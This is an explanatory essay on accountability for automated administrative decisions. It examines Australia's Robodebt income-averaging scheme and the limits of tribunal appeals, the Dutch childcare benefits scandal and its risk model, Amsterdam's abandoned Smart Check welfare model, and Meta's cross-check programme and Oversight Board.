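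Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and staff had occasionally used it before, usually with the person's agreement. But the department had evidence that it worked badly on a large scale. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) cites an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand.

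The student could disprove the debt with old payslips, if she still had them. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. The letters went to whatever address the department had on file, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the first online version.

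Well before anyone appealed, Robodebt did badly at giving people notice of their debts and reasons for them. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### The route to the tribunal

Someone who disputed a debt first had to ask the department to reconsider it, a step the department had added and the law did not require. Another official then conducted the formal internal review required by law. Only then could they go to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that looked at the facts again and could replace the department's decision with its own.

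Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal could hear a case only after the department had made a final decision, and that the department also routinely refused to make one, or delayed it when people pressed. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years, estimates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached it, out of 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Nobody knows how many people gave up after losing an internal review, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its files.

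People who reached the tribunal usually won, though published counts of the rulings differ. The Royal Commission's figure is 431, which the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* also gives. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the tribunal's president, Kyrou (2024) cites pages 553 and 556 of the Commission's report for this figure and gives the period as 2016 to 2022. The minister Bill Shorten gives 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript from Parliament, and Carney gives about 210. The Commission issued a corrected edition of its report four days after the first, so 424 may be an earlier count.

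In all 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging to calculate some or all of it. Only some of the decisions also held that averaging was unlawful, which may be why Carney's number is lower. In about 114 other cases the tribunal accepted averaging, so people won roughly four out of five cases. According to The Canberra Times, the Commission found that the decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law. The two groups add up to 545 decisions, or about one for every 1,450 debts. This is somewhat more than Carney estimated, but it does not affect his argument.

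### Why the department could lose and carry on

Carney made the best-known ruling on 8 March 2017. Before deciding, he put legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions that left two of the questions unanswered, and it did not attend. Carney held that an average of someone's annual pay could not prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight, and so could not establish a debt.

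This reasoning applied to nearly every averaged debt, but the ruling covered only one person, and other tribunal members did not have to follow it. In each case it lost, the department did what the tribunal directed, usually by getting better evidence of that person's earnings, but it continued to average everyone else's. Officials justified this partly by saying that some tribunal members accepted the method.

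Secrecy did a great deal to help the scheme survive these rulings. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so another person with an identical debt could not find the ruling that would have won her case. Under its duty to litigate fairly, the department should have told the tribunal about that ruling in later cases, but it did not. It also never appealed to the second tier, where it would have had to defend averaging in a forum that usually published its decisions. Kyrou quotes a recommendation from May 2018 not to challenge one ruling, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

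A government that loses a case can appeal if it thinks the tribunal was wrong, or it can change its policy. Shorten told Parliament that his predecessors had instead chosen to pretend the decisions weren't happening. The department's lawyers had concluded that the rulings contained no legal error to appeal against. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the appeals branch, accepted before the Commission that not appealing the March 2017 ruling amounted to admitting it was correct.

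Bundy had not read that ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that she told the Commission her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. Someone in the department had already selected this one, however, for a summary of cases that Bundy sent to the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, by 18 May 2017. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in tribunal decisions. The law also required the head of the Department of Social Services to consider relevant rulings, but the Commission found that nobody had passed them on.

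In a comparable Dutch scandal, the courts deferred to the welfare agency for years. Australia's tribunal mostly ruled correctly, but its rulings had little effect on the scheme. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. That is about 4,000 each working day, nine times the total number of cases it lost from 2016 to 2022.

In September 2017 Carney learned that his time on the tribunal was over. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, found too little evidence to infer that his departure was part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny. He was now free to criticise the scheme publicly, which he did in a journal article in April 2018. The article and a later tribunal ruling that relied on it led the Department of Social Services to ask outside lawyers whether averaging was legal.

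### Legal advice and the Ombudsman

Officials had known about the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in February 2015 a briefing for ministers noted that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change, and Cabinet approved it.

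By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry. Unlike a tribunal member deciding one appeal, an Ombudsman can examine a whole scheme and publish the findings. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then.

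The Ombudsman decided not to raise the question of legal authority, and in April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that Robodebt was legal. Although he was independent, he relied on the departments' account of their own scheme, much as the reviewers of the Minab target relied on one database entry.

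Other warnings also failed to stop the scheme. In 2017 the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report for the Department of Human Services. The Commission concluded that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, then decided it should not be delivered. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department paid the bill and never asked for a final version.

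In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a section on the scheme's legality for a follow-up report. Renée Leon, by then secretary of the Department of Human Services, told him the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section. The Commission found that her real aim was to avoid public and political scrutiny. Carney adds that the Ombudsman's office already had strong powers but did not use them, out of a habit of "keeping in with government".

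### The court cases and the bill

In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Within a week the department had recalculated it, and it chose to argue that she now owed nothing, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. It had taken the same approach with the tribunal. But the case had made government lawyers examine the debt's legal basis properly. In March they advised that it had none, and in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, agreed that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

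A second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a public court declaration to the same effect. Shortly before, on 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

Recipients started a class action on the day of the announcement, and the government settled it a year later. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and in total repaid or wrote off A$1.751 billion. The scheme was part of a budget package that ministers had expected to save A$1.7 billion. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further settlement that added A$475 million in compensation. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that the government planned to exempt the payments, which will go to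 about 125,000 people, from tax and income tests. Without the exemption, the compensation might have reduced some people's benefits.

The financial harm is the easiest to count. The Commission thought some people had undoubtedly paid money they did not owe because they could not prove otherwise. The New Daily reports that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. There are no good figures on how much Robodebt reduced recipients' trust in the government, or how many people it put off claiming benefits. Trends in claims wouldn't show how many people were put off, because claims also depend on unemployment and the pandemic began a few months after averaging stopped.

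The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, that body's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

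The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Campbell, Musolino and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions by the two were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. In Bovens's terms, the officials had to explain themselves and a forum passed judgement, but this happened 11 years after the Cabinet submission, and the hearings were private.

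### Can appeals correct a system?

Carney argues that individual appeals cannot correct this kind of error, however good the tribunal is. The people affected are often poor or ill, and each stage of a challenge takes time and effort, so very few finish. Software can produce as many debts in a week as staff used to produce in a year. Even a clear ruling may change nothing outside the case, because officials and ministers want to keep the savings.

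He also points out that the courts stopped Robodebt only because it was illegal, and that there might be no realistic way to stop a lawful scheme that made bad factual errors. Britain's experience gives this concern some support. After similar findings about how the Universal Credit benefit treated irregular wages, the British government refused to change the general rule and successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

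The Australian government says it has since changed what happens after a tribunal ruling. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. Its leaders must look for systemic problems and report them to ministers. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing, and it must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions. A senior panel can take important cases, and other members who are not judges must consider its rulings. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that can investigate systemic problems. The council had lost its funding in the same budget that launched Robodebt. Since 2025 officials have had a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

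Kyrou believes the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017 under these rules. He concedes the department could have settled a test case to avoid a ruling, but says the president could still have alerted ministers and the council.

This is a good answer to part of Carney's argument. If one ruling can lead to a correction for everybody, the tribunal needs only one suitable case, so it matters less that only one debt in 2,000 gets there. Carney calls the new powers a considerable advance. But after a referral, the law only requires a department to report within three months on what it has done, not to fix the problem.

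Early experience is mixed. In 2024 the old tribunal found that officials had apparently assigned some people's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. The new tribunal made this its first systemic referral, but the council decided not to investigate. Neither tribunal caught a separate problem. Automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments had not complied with the law since April 2022, which the responsible department eventually noticed itself. The new tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by July. Second-tier hearings in these cases are no longer public.

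The government has done less about automation itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that it consider creating a body to audit automated decision systems and a consistent legal framework for them. The framework would require a clear path to review, plain explanations and rules that independent experts can examine. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It rejected a further recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, in which officials had hidden the use of averaging.

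The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still listed the legal framework and the audit body as "ongoing", and in 2026 Carney found that the government had not yet settled which automated steps count as decisions that people can challenge. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose their use of automated decisions that significantly affect people, but Carney notes that they will not have to reveal how the systems work. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) describes a private member's bill that would go further by making transparency, human oversight and a right to review compulsory as automated decisions spread through aged care and disability support.

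## Dutch welfare algorithms: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch parents who had to repay childcare benefit could take the tax authority to court, much as Australians could take Centrelink to a tribunal. But until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court read the law the same way the authority did, so most of these parents lost. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims of the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). Amsterdam wanted to avoid a similar scandal when it built a model for screening welfare applications, and it asked a council representing benefit recipients for its opinion before using the model on anyone.

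### How the model chose parents

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It pays in advance and settles the final amount afterwards, so there are always some parents who have to pay a little back. The tax authority ran the scheme, and from 2013 to 2019 it used a "risk classification model" to select claims for an official to examine by hand.

Data analysts and enforcement staff first chose indicators, facts about a parent that past experience suggested were linked to incorrect claims. The software weighted the indicators and combined them into a risk score. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an annex to a letter to parliament, lists the indicators by year. They include the distance between home and nursery, the number of times a parent had moved house, outstanding debts and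 the number of people registered at the address. Few of these raised the score in every case, because the model weighed them together. For example, two people at one address could be a single parent and a child, which is normal for a childcare claim, or two adults without children, which is unusual.

The Dutch finance ministry's letter *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) highlights two ways nationality entered the model. One indicator recorded whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Another recorded how long the parent had held a citizen number, which can reveal a recent immigrant because people born in the country get theirs early in life. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats this as discrimination, and the Dutch data protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful in 2020.

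The authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone, so a high score did damage before any official had looked at the claim. Its fraud teams had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their own methods, which gave them a reason to find fraud. Parents, journalists and members of parliament could not find out that the model existed. When the ministry later tried to reconstruct whom the model had selected, it could no longer retrieve the scores for 2014.

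Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The authority also suspected many families because it distrusted the agency that arranged their childminder, and it stopped the benefit of every parent who used that agency. What happened to a parent after that depended on the recovery rule, however the authority had found them.

### How a €100 shortfall became a debt of €11,520

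Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they paid their share late or not in full, or if a signature was missing from the contract, the authority could take back everything it had paid.

Suppose a couple on a low income have a childcare bill of €12,000 a year. The state reimburses up to 96% for such families, so they receive €11,520 and owe the nursery the other €480. They pay only €380 of it. A proportionate rule would reimburse 96% of the €11,900 that the nursery actually received:

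0.96 × 11,900 = €11,424.

The couple would then have to repay €96, the difference between €11,520 and €11,424. Under the strict rule they had to repay the full €11,520, or 120 times as much. If they made the same mistake three years running, they owed €34,560, even though the nursery had looked after their child the whole time and had received nearly all its money.

The rule cost the poorest families the most. A family on a high income gets back about a third of its costs, so the same mistake would have cost it roughly €4,000. The authority had a second label for people it had already marked as fraudsters. If they owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year, it recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. Parents with that label could not repay in instalments. The couple in the example would have exceeded both limits with a single year's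 benefit.

### The couple's objection and appeal

The couple first learn of a problem when the payments stop and they have to find €1,000 a month for the nursery or take their child out. An official asks for more proof that they are entitled to the benefit. They send what they have and ask what is missing. Amnesty International found that parents who asked this often got no answer, and that the authority consistently refused to explain its decisions. The authority then sets the couple's benefit at zero without giving them a reason they could dispute.

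The parents' first remedy is an objection, which the authority decides itself. Some parents waited more than two years for an answer. After that they can go to a district court, where the judge works from a file compiled by the authority. The authority sometimes left relevant documents out of the file. A missing letter could matter a great deal if the dispute was about whether the parents had replied to it.

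The last step is the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for most disputes with the government. It was independent and could overturn the authority's decision. But for years it held that the benefits law required the authority to recover the whole amount if the parents could not show that they had paid all their costs. District judges who read the law more leniently risked being overturned on appeal.

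On 23 October 2019 the court decided that the authority could weigh the consequences for the family and reduce the amount after all. Parliament had not changed the law, so this milder reading had presumably been available all along. There were respectable arguments for the earlier, strict reading. The wording of the law was strict, parliament had wanted to be tough on fraud, judges should not rewrite a statute because its results are harsh, and a uniform rule treats everybody alike. But in a 2021 review of its own rulings, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

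Judicial deference of this kind does more harm than a single bad ruling, because officials conclude that their practice is lawful and lawyers see less reason to bring the next case. Robodebt continued in Australia even though most of the tribunal's rulings went against the government, whereas the Dutch authority could point to rulings in its favour.

### The memo of March 2017

The most notorious group of cases began in 2014, when the authority stopped the benefit of several hundred families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. The authority's staff called the group CAF 11, or "Hawaii". On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled against the authority in one of these cases.

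Five days later Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits service whose job was to ensure it followed the law, wrote a memo about the case. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax news site that summarised a report by the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, the memo listed the court's criticisms, objections left untouched for over two years, unanswered questions and incorrect legal grounds for stopping payments. Palmen concluded that the authority had acted reprehensibly. She advised it to change course and offer the parents compensation in a settlement.

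This was good internal review. Within a week of the ruling, someone with the right expertise had looked at the file, seen what was wrong and told her superiors how to fix it. The authority did not follow her advice and went on fighting parents in court for years.

The prime minister later commissioned an inquiry into what had happened to the memo. PwC's resulting report, *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), shows that it circulated fairly widely among officials in the spring of 2017 and again in June 2019. In 2017 it led to a working group on compensation and to talks with the lawyer of some of the parents, but the service's management team heard about the group's progress once at most. Some managers wanted to wait for the National Ombudsman, who was investigating the case. In August 2017 he reported that the treatment of 232 families had been disproportionately harsh,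 but the authority still did not pay compensation.

Parents could not use the memo because they did not know about it. A judge who had seen it might have asked why the authority was defending decisions that its own legal specialist considered unlawful. According to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), the letter that accompanied the reconstruction when it went to parliament, members of parliament received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and all of it on 4 December, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it. The government has since agreed that following her advice would have prevented much suffering.

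It came out only because a parliamentary committee was already investigating the scandal. The committee questioned ministers and officials in public. In its report of 17 December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), it found breaches of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office.

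### Compensation in 2026

Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), her progress report for the end of 2025, counts 69,577 parents who applied and 43,753 whom the government recognised as victims. Each recognised parent gets at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The sum includes €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. The state has also cancelled about €1.06 billion that families owed to public bodies.

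Officials decided who qualified in two rounds. They first did a quick check of each application. Later, a caseworker went through the records year by year and asked the parents for their own account. The second round identified about 14,740 parents as victims whom the first had not recognised, a third of the total. The ministry attributes this to having more time and information, and to giving parents more room to tell their story. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed, but they are a reason to be cautious about any review that relies on the file alone.

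Parents who lost more than the standard amount covers, such as a house or a business, can claim for additional damage. In July, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from Palmen to parliament, reported over 20,000 of these claims and projected a total of about 26,000. The committee that used to assess them one by one would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving people to two faster routes that mostly use fixed amounts for each kind of harm. It aims to finish compensating everyone by the end of 2027. In September, Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation running one of these routes was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675.

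Under Dutch law, people facing such delays can demand a decision, and the government owes them a penalty if it still does not decide in time. By the end of 2025 the compensation office had paid more than €59 million in penalties. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The court now firmly supported the parents, but it could not make the overloaded office work faster.

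There is also a dispute about whether the government has recognised too many people as victims. In June the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven sources close to the assessments, that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that help for real victims slowed as a result.

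Palmen calls the story incorrect and incomplete. The dispute is about parents who lost their benefit because they had supposedly not answered a letter. Old postal records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parents replied. Palmen says only reassessing everyone would settle the matter, and she refuses to put the parents through that. Her refusal is humane, but it means nobody will be able to check NRC's figure. Proper records of the authority's correspondence would have prevented much of the dispute.

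Compensating the children is harder still. They never applied for a benefit and received no letters, but they lived with the debts. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother from whom the authority had reclaimed large sums over eight years. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court found that the children could not rely on the rules the authority broke, because those rules protect the parent who applies. But the state also had a general duty of care towards the children, because it could foresee that the family would fall into serious financial need. The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children could not assume the same result.

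Some families also lost custody of their children for a time. The government had promised to review the files of all children removed from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that this review is not going ahead for now.

The ministry asks parents what they think of the compensation process. In the third quarter of 2025, they gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10 and their personal caseworker 8.2. Parents who had filed an objection mostly found the staff humane and felt they had enough room to tell their story, but only a minority thought the final decision did justice to their situation. This suggests that a courteous hearing may not be enough. The scores measure satisfaction with a service, and a parent can like her caseworker without trusting the state again. National trust figures could hardly isolate the scandal's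 effect on the wider public, because the government fell in the middle of a pandemic.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam pays welfare benefits to residents who cannot support themselves. Its staff review new applications for mistakes and pass doubtful ones to an investigator. Smart Check was a machine-learning model meant to take over this initial review. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* presents it as deliberately designed to avoid the secrecy and bias of the national childcare benefits scandal.

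Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined Smart Check's code and data, describes the model as a copy of the human screening step. A flag from the model did not in itself lead to a refusal. The model used city records, such as an applicant's assets, addresses and earlier claims, but not nationality, gender or age.

Amsterdam prepared thoroughly for Smart Check. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for the model, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical review. The tax authority, by contrast, approved a data protection assessment of its childcare model in March 2021, more than a year after the model went out of use.

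Bias testing began before the pilot. The developers trained the model on past investigations, which was risky because the data reflected whom officials chose to investigate as well as who had made mistakes. They then compared how often the model flagged people from different groups whose applications were in order. Braun, Geiger and Guo (2025), in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, the French version of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review, report that the model at first wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team reduced the gap by changing how much each past case counted in training.

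The city also took the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed it. Its members worried about discrimination and objected to treating everyone who asks for help as a possible fraudster. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who had informally advised the city for almost two years, also objected. He told Braun and colleagues that he nearly fell off his chair when he heard that an algorithm would assess every application. He thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to applicants' rights.

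### Why the city went ahead, and why it stopped

The council could advise but not veto, and officials thought they had a good answer to its concerns. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed Smart Check would make the system fairer and more transparent. Caseworkers have prejudices too, and a model's errors are easier to measure than a caseworker's hunches. On this view, the council's objections were predictions that a pilot would test.

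That is a strong reply to the worry about discrimination, but it does not address the other objection. If it is wrong to score poor people for suspicion at all, a pilot with excellent results would still be wrong. The city probably didn't notice that it was treating a disagreement about whether to score people as a question about how well it could score them, because its tests could measure only the latter.

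The model then failed those tests. When the city piloted Smart Check on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in a different direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The earlier correction had fitted the old cases, but the new applicants were different. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation, and it flagged more people. The Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date. By then the city had spent roughly half a million euros.

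So the council did not stop Smart Check. It is hard to say how much its opposition contributed to the outcome, though officials who have already heard such objections will find it harder to explain away a bad result. The city had also said beforehand what it would measure, and it accepted the results, whereas the tax authority carried on despite a damning memo from its own lawyer.

Consultation still let the council ask whether the city should score applicants at all, and the council did so before the model had flagged anyone. Appeals could not have done this. An applicant can appeal if the city refuses her benefit. But if Smart Check had flagged her by mistake, an investigator might have gone through her bank statements, found nothing and approved the payment a few weeks late. She would have had no refusal to appeal against, and might not have known that a model had selected her. Thousands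 of such investigations could take place without any reaching a judge. A judge who did hear a case would ask only the narrower question of whether the city had treated that applicant lawfully.

The council had no power to insist on an answer. Bovens does not count consultation as accountability, and Amsterdam shows why the distinction matters. If the pilot had gone well, the council would have been left with the same objections and no way to enforce them. A body like this would be stronger if the city had to reply to its advice in writing before a pilot, or needed a vote of elected councillors to override it. Proposals for public participation in decisions about frontier AI raise the same question of how much power to give the people consulted.

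The council's view does not seem to have been unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of research on attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, reports that offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change the fundamental opposition among the people affected. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups while a system is being developed.

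## Meta's cross-check programme and its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses extra checks to protect certain users, whereas the Dutch tax authority used them on people it suspected. Under its cross-check programme, Meta keeps a list of accounts that includes those of politicians, celebrities and large advertisers. If a moderator or software flags a post from one of these accounts as breaking the rules, Meta normally leaves it up until more staff have looked at it. Meta removes most other people's flagged posts straight away.

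Much of the public information about cross-check comes from the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up and pays for. The Board can overrule the company on individual posts.

### A million mistakes a day

When the Board began studying cross-check, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, for example by deleting a post or covering it with a warning. In the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, from December 2022, members worked out what this would mean if Meta got 99% of its decisions right:

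100,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000,000 mistakes a day.

The 99% figure is an assumption. Meta argues that it can't prevent every mistake, but that cross-check lets it review decisions again where a wrongful removal would do the most damage. It gave the Board examples of posts it had removed by mistake, such as reports from war zones that mentioned banned groups, photographs of breast reconstruction after cancer surgery, and posts in which members of minorities had repeated an insult to condemn it. Its officials also worried about cutting off communication during a disaster.

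The Board accepted that a system for preventing mistakes could be useful, but it objected to how Meta chose whom to protect and to the harm posts could cause while awaiting review.

### Up to five reviews for a listed account

Meta's list covered governments and politicians, media organisations, businesses, creators, people involved in major world events, accounts it had often penalised by mistake, and accounts that posed a legal risk. A business could qualify by spending or earning enough on Meta's apps. Meta also considered how senior the executive dealing with the consequences of a mistake would have to be, and it reserved a special rating for cases that might reach the chief executive.

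Suppose that in 2022 a program flagged a listed politician's post as a threat. The post stayed up, and people could keep sharing it, while a regional team that knew the country reviewed it. If the team agreed that the post broke the rules, it passed the case to the Early Response Team, the first reviewers with authority to remove the post. They could also apply exceptions that ordinary moderators couldn't, such as one for newsworthy posts. In difficult cases they could bring in policy, legal and communications staff, and then Meta's senior leaders. Counting the original flag, a post could go through five reviews. If any reviewer after the flag found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

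One reviewer could have stopped the Minab strike too, and that would have saved lives. But leaving a post online can also hurt people, including anyone it threatens or exposes. A calculation with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Meta removes a listed user's harmless post only if the regional team and the Early Response Team both wrongly condemn it:

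0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

An ordinary user would lose the same post after the first mistaken flag. But if the listed user's post really is harmful, it stays up for good if either team wrongly clears it:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19%.

With all four later reviews, this rises to about 34%. Senior reviewers ought to have an error rate below 10%, but the Board could not find out whether they did. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it compared the accuracy of cross-check with that of ordinary moderation. Meta tracked how often later reviewers overturned the original flag, which varied from 30% to 90% for listed accounts, but that rate doesn't show whether the later reviewers were right.

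Harmful posts also did damage while they waited for review because, as Meta told the Board, people mostly see a post when it is new. Meta wanted the regional team to decide within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the post was. A final decision took more than five days on average, and one post waited 222 days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria.

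The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The Guardian reported that the video stayed online for more than a day and that people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta took it down. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It later admitted to the Oversight Board that it had only removed the content, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta afterwards signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

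### Second reviews for everyone else

Meta also developed a version of cross-check that was open, in principle, to every user, and finished introducing it in early 2022. An algorithm scored flagged posts on factors such as likely reach, the sensitivity of the topic and the probability of a mistake, and queued the highest-scoring ones for a second review. Second reviewers overturned the flag in 70% to 80% of the cases they looked at. This is probably the best evidence for Meta's argument that second reviews are worthwhile.

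Meta guaranteed a second review only to listed accounts, and staff had to review those accounts' posts first. If nobody reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Many of the posts it removed this way were probably harmless.

About 0.01% of flagged content went through cross-check to reviewers who could apply every exception. Out of 100 million enforcement attempts a day, that would be about 10,000. Even if all of those were mistakes and the reviewers corrected every one, they would have fixed 1% of the Board's hypothetical million mistakes a day.

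The benefits also went disproportionately to rich countries. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the content that Meta reviewed because the account that posted it was on the list. Meta earned about 12 times as much per user there as in the Asia-Pacific region.

### What outsiders knew about the list

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal revealed how cross-check worked, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, that included a confidential internal review from 2019. *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes the reviewers' conclusion that favouritism towards listed users was widespread and "not publicly defensible". The reviewers also wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." The people affected had never seen the review, so they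 could not use it, as with Sandra Palmen's memo at the Dutch tax authority.

The Board had learned of cross-check a few months earlier, while deciding whether Meta had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts. Meta did not mention the programme in the material it first sent, and described it only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had received special treatment. After the leak, the Board concluded that Meta had "not been fully forthcoming".

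For its 2022 opinion, the Board asked Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and 5 not at all. The Board also asked repeatedly to see the cross-check list. Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a version without names, citing its users' privacy. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, the Board learned little more than that they existed. It therefore could not tell whether journalists and dissidents in a particular country had the same protection as that country's officials. It did learn that Meta had a team for enrolling every eligible government official but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders.

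Meta also confirmed that it exempted some accounts from particular rules altogether, mostly rules on spam and impersonation. It applied about a thousand of these exemptions a day. It said that separate teams had previously granted overlapping exemptions without coordinating, so some accounts escaped many penalties. This partly supports the 2019 review's claim that some listed users faced no consequences.

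The public knew much less. If someone reported a threatening post by a listed politician, Meta did not tell them that the account had special protection or that a decision might take longer. It didn't tell account holders that they were on the list either. In mid-2022, about a third of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board.

### The changes Meta accepted and refused

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, declined 5 and was still assessing one, according to its published response, last updated in October 2024. It agreed to clear the backlog, audit the list and, where it could, separate accounts included for public-interest reasons from those included for business reasons. It also said it already removed some extremely serious content before the extra reviews were finished.

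Delays seem to have fallen sharply. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year report from December 2025, cites Meta's figures for the first half of 2023, in which the time to a decision for 90% of cross-check cases was 96% shorter than in the previous six months. A cut of that size would turn a 12-day wait into about half a day. The figure leaves out a tenth of the cases, though, and if those were the slowest, it doesn't cover waits like the 222-day one.

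Meta refused most of the changes that would have let outsiders see how the programme operated. It would not publicly mark the accounts of listed politicians and business partners, or tell people who reported a protected account that special procedures applied. It also declined to publish how many views harmful posts received during the delay. It would not let users apply to join the list, or require those already on it to separately promise to follow the rules.

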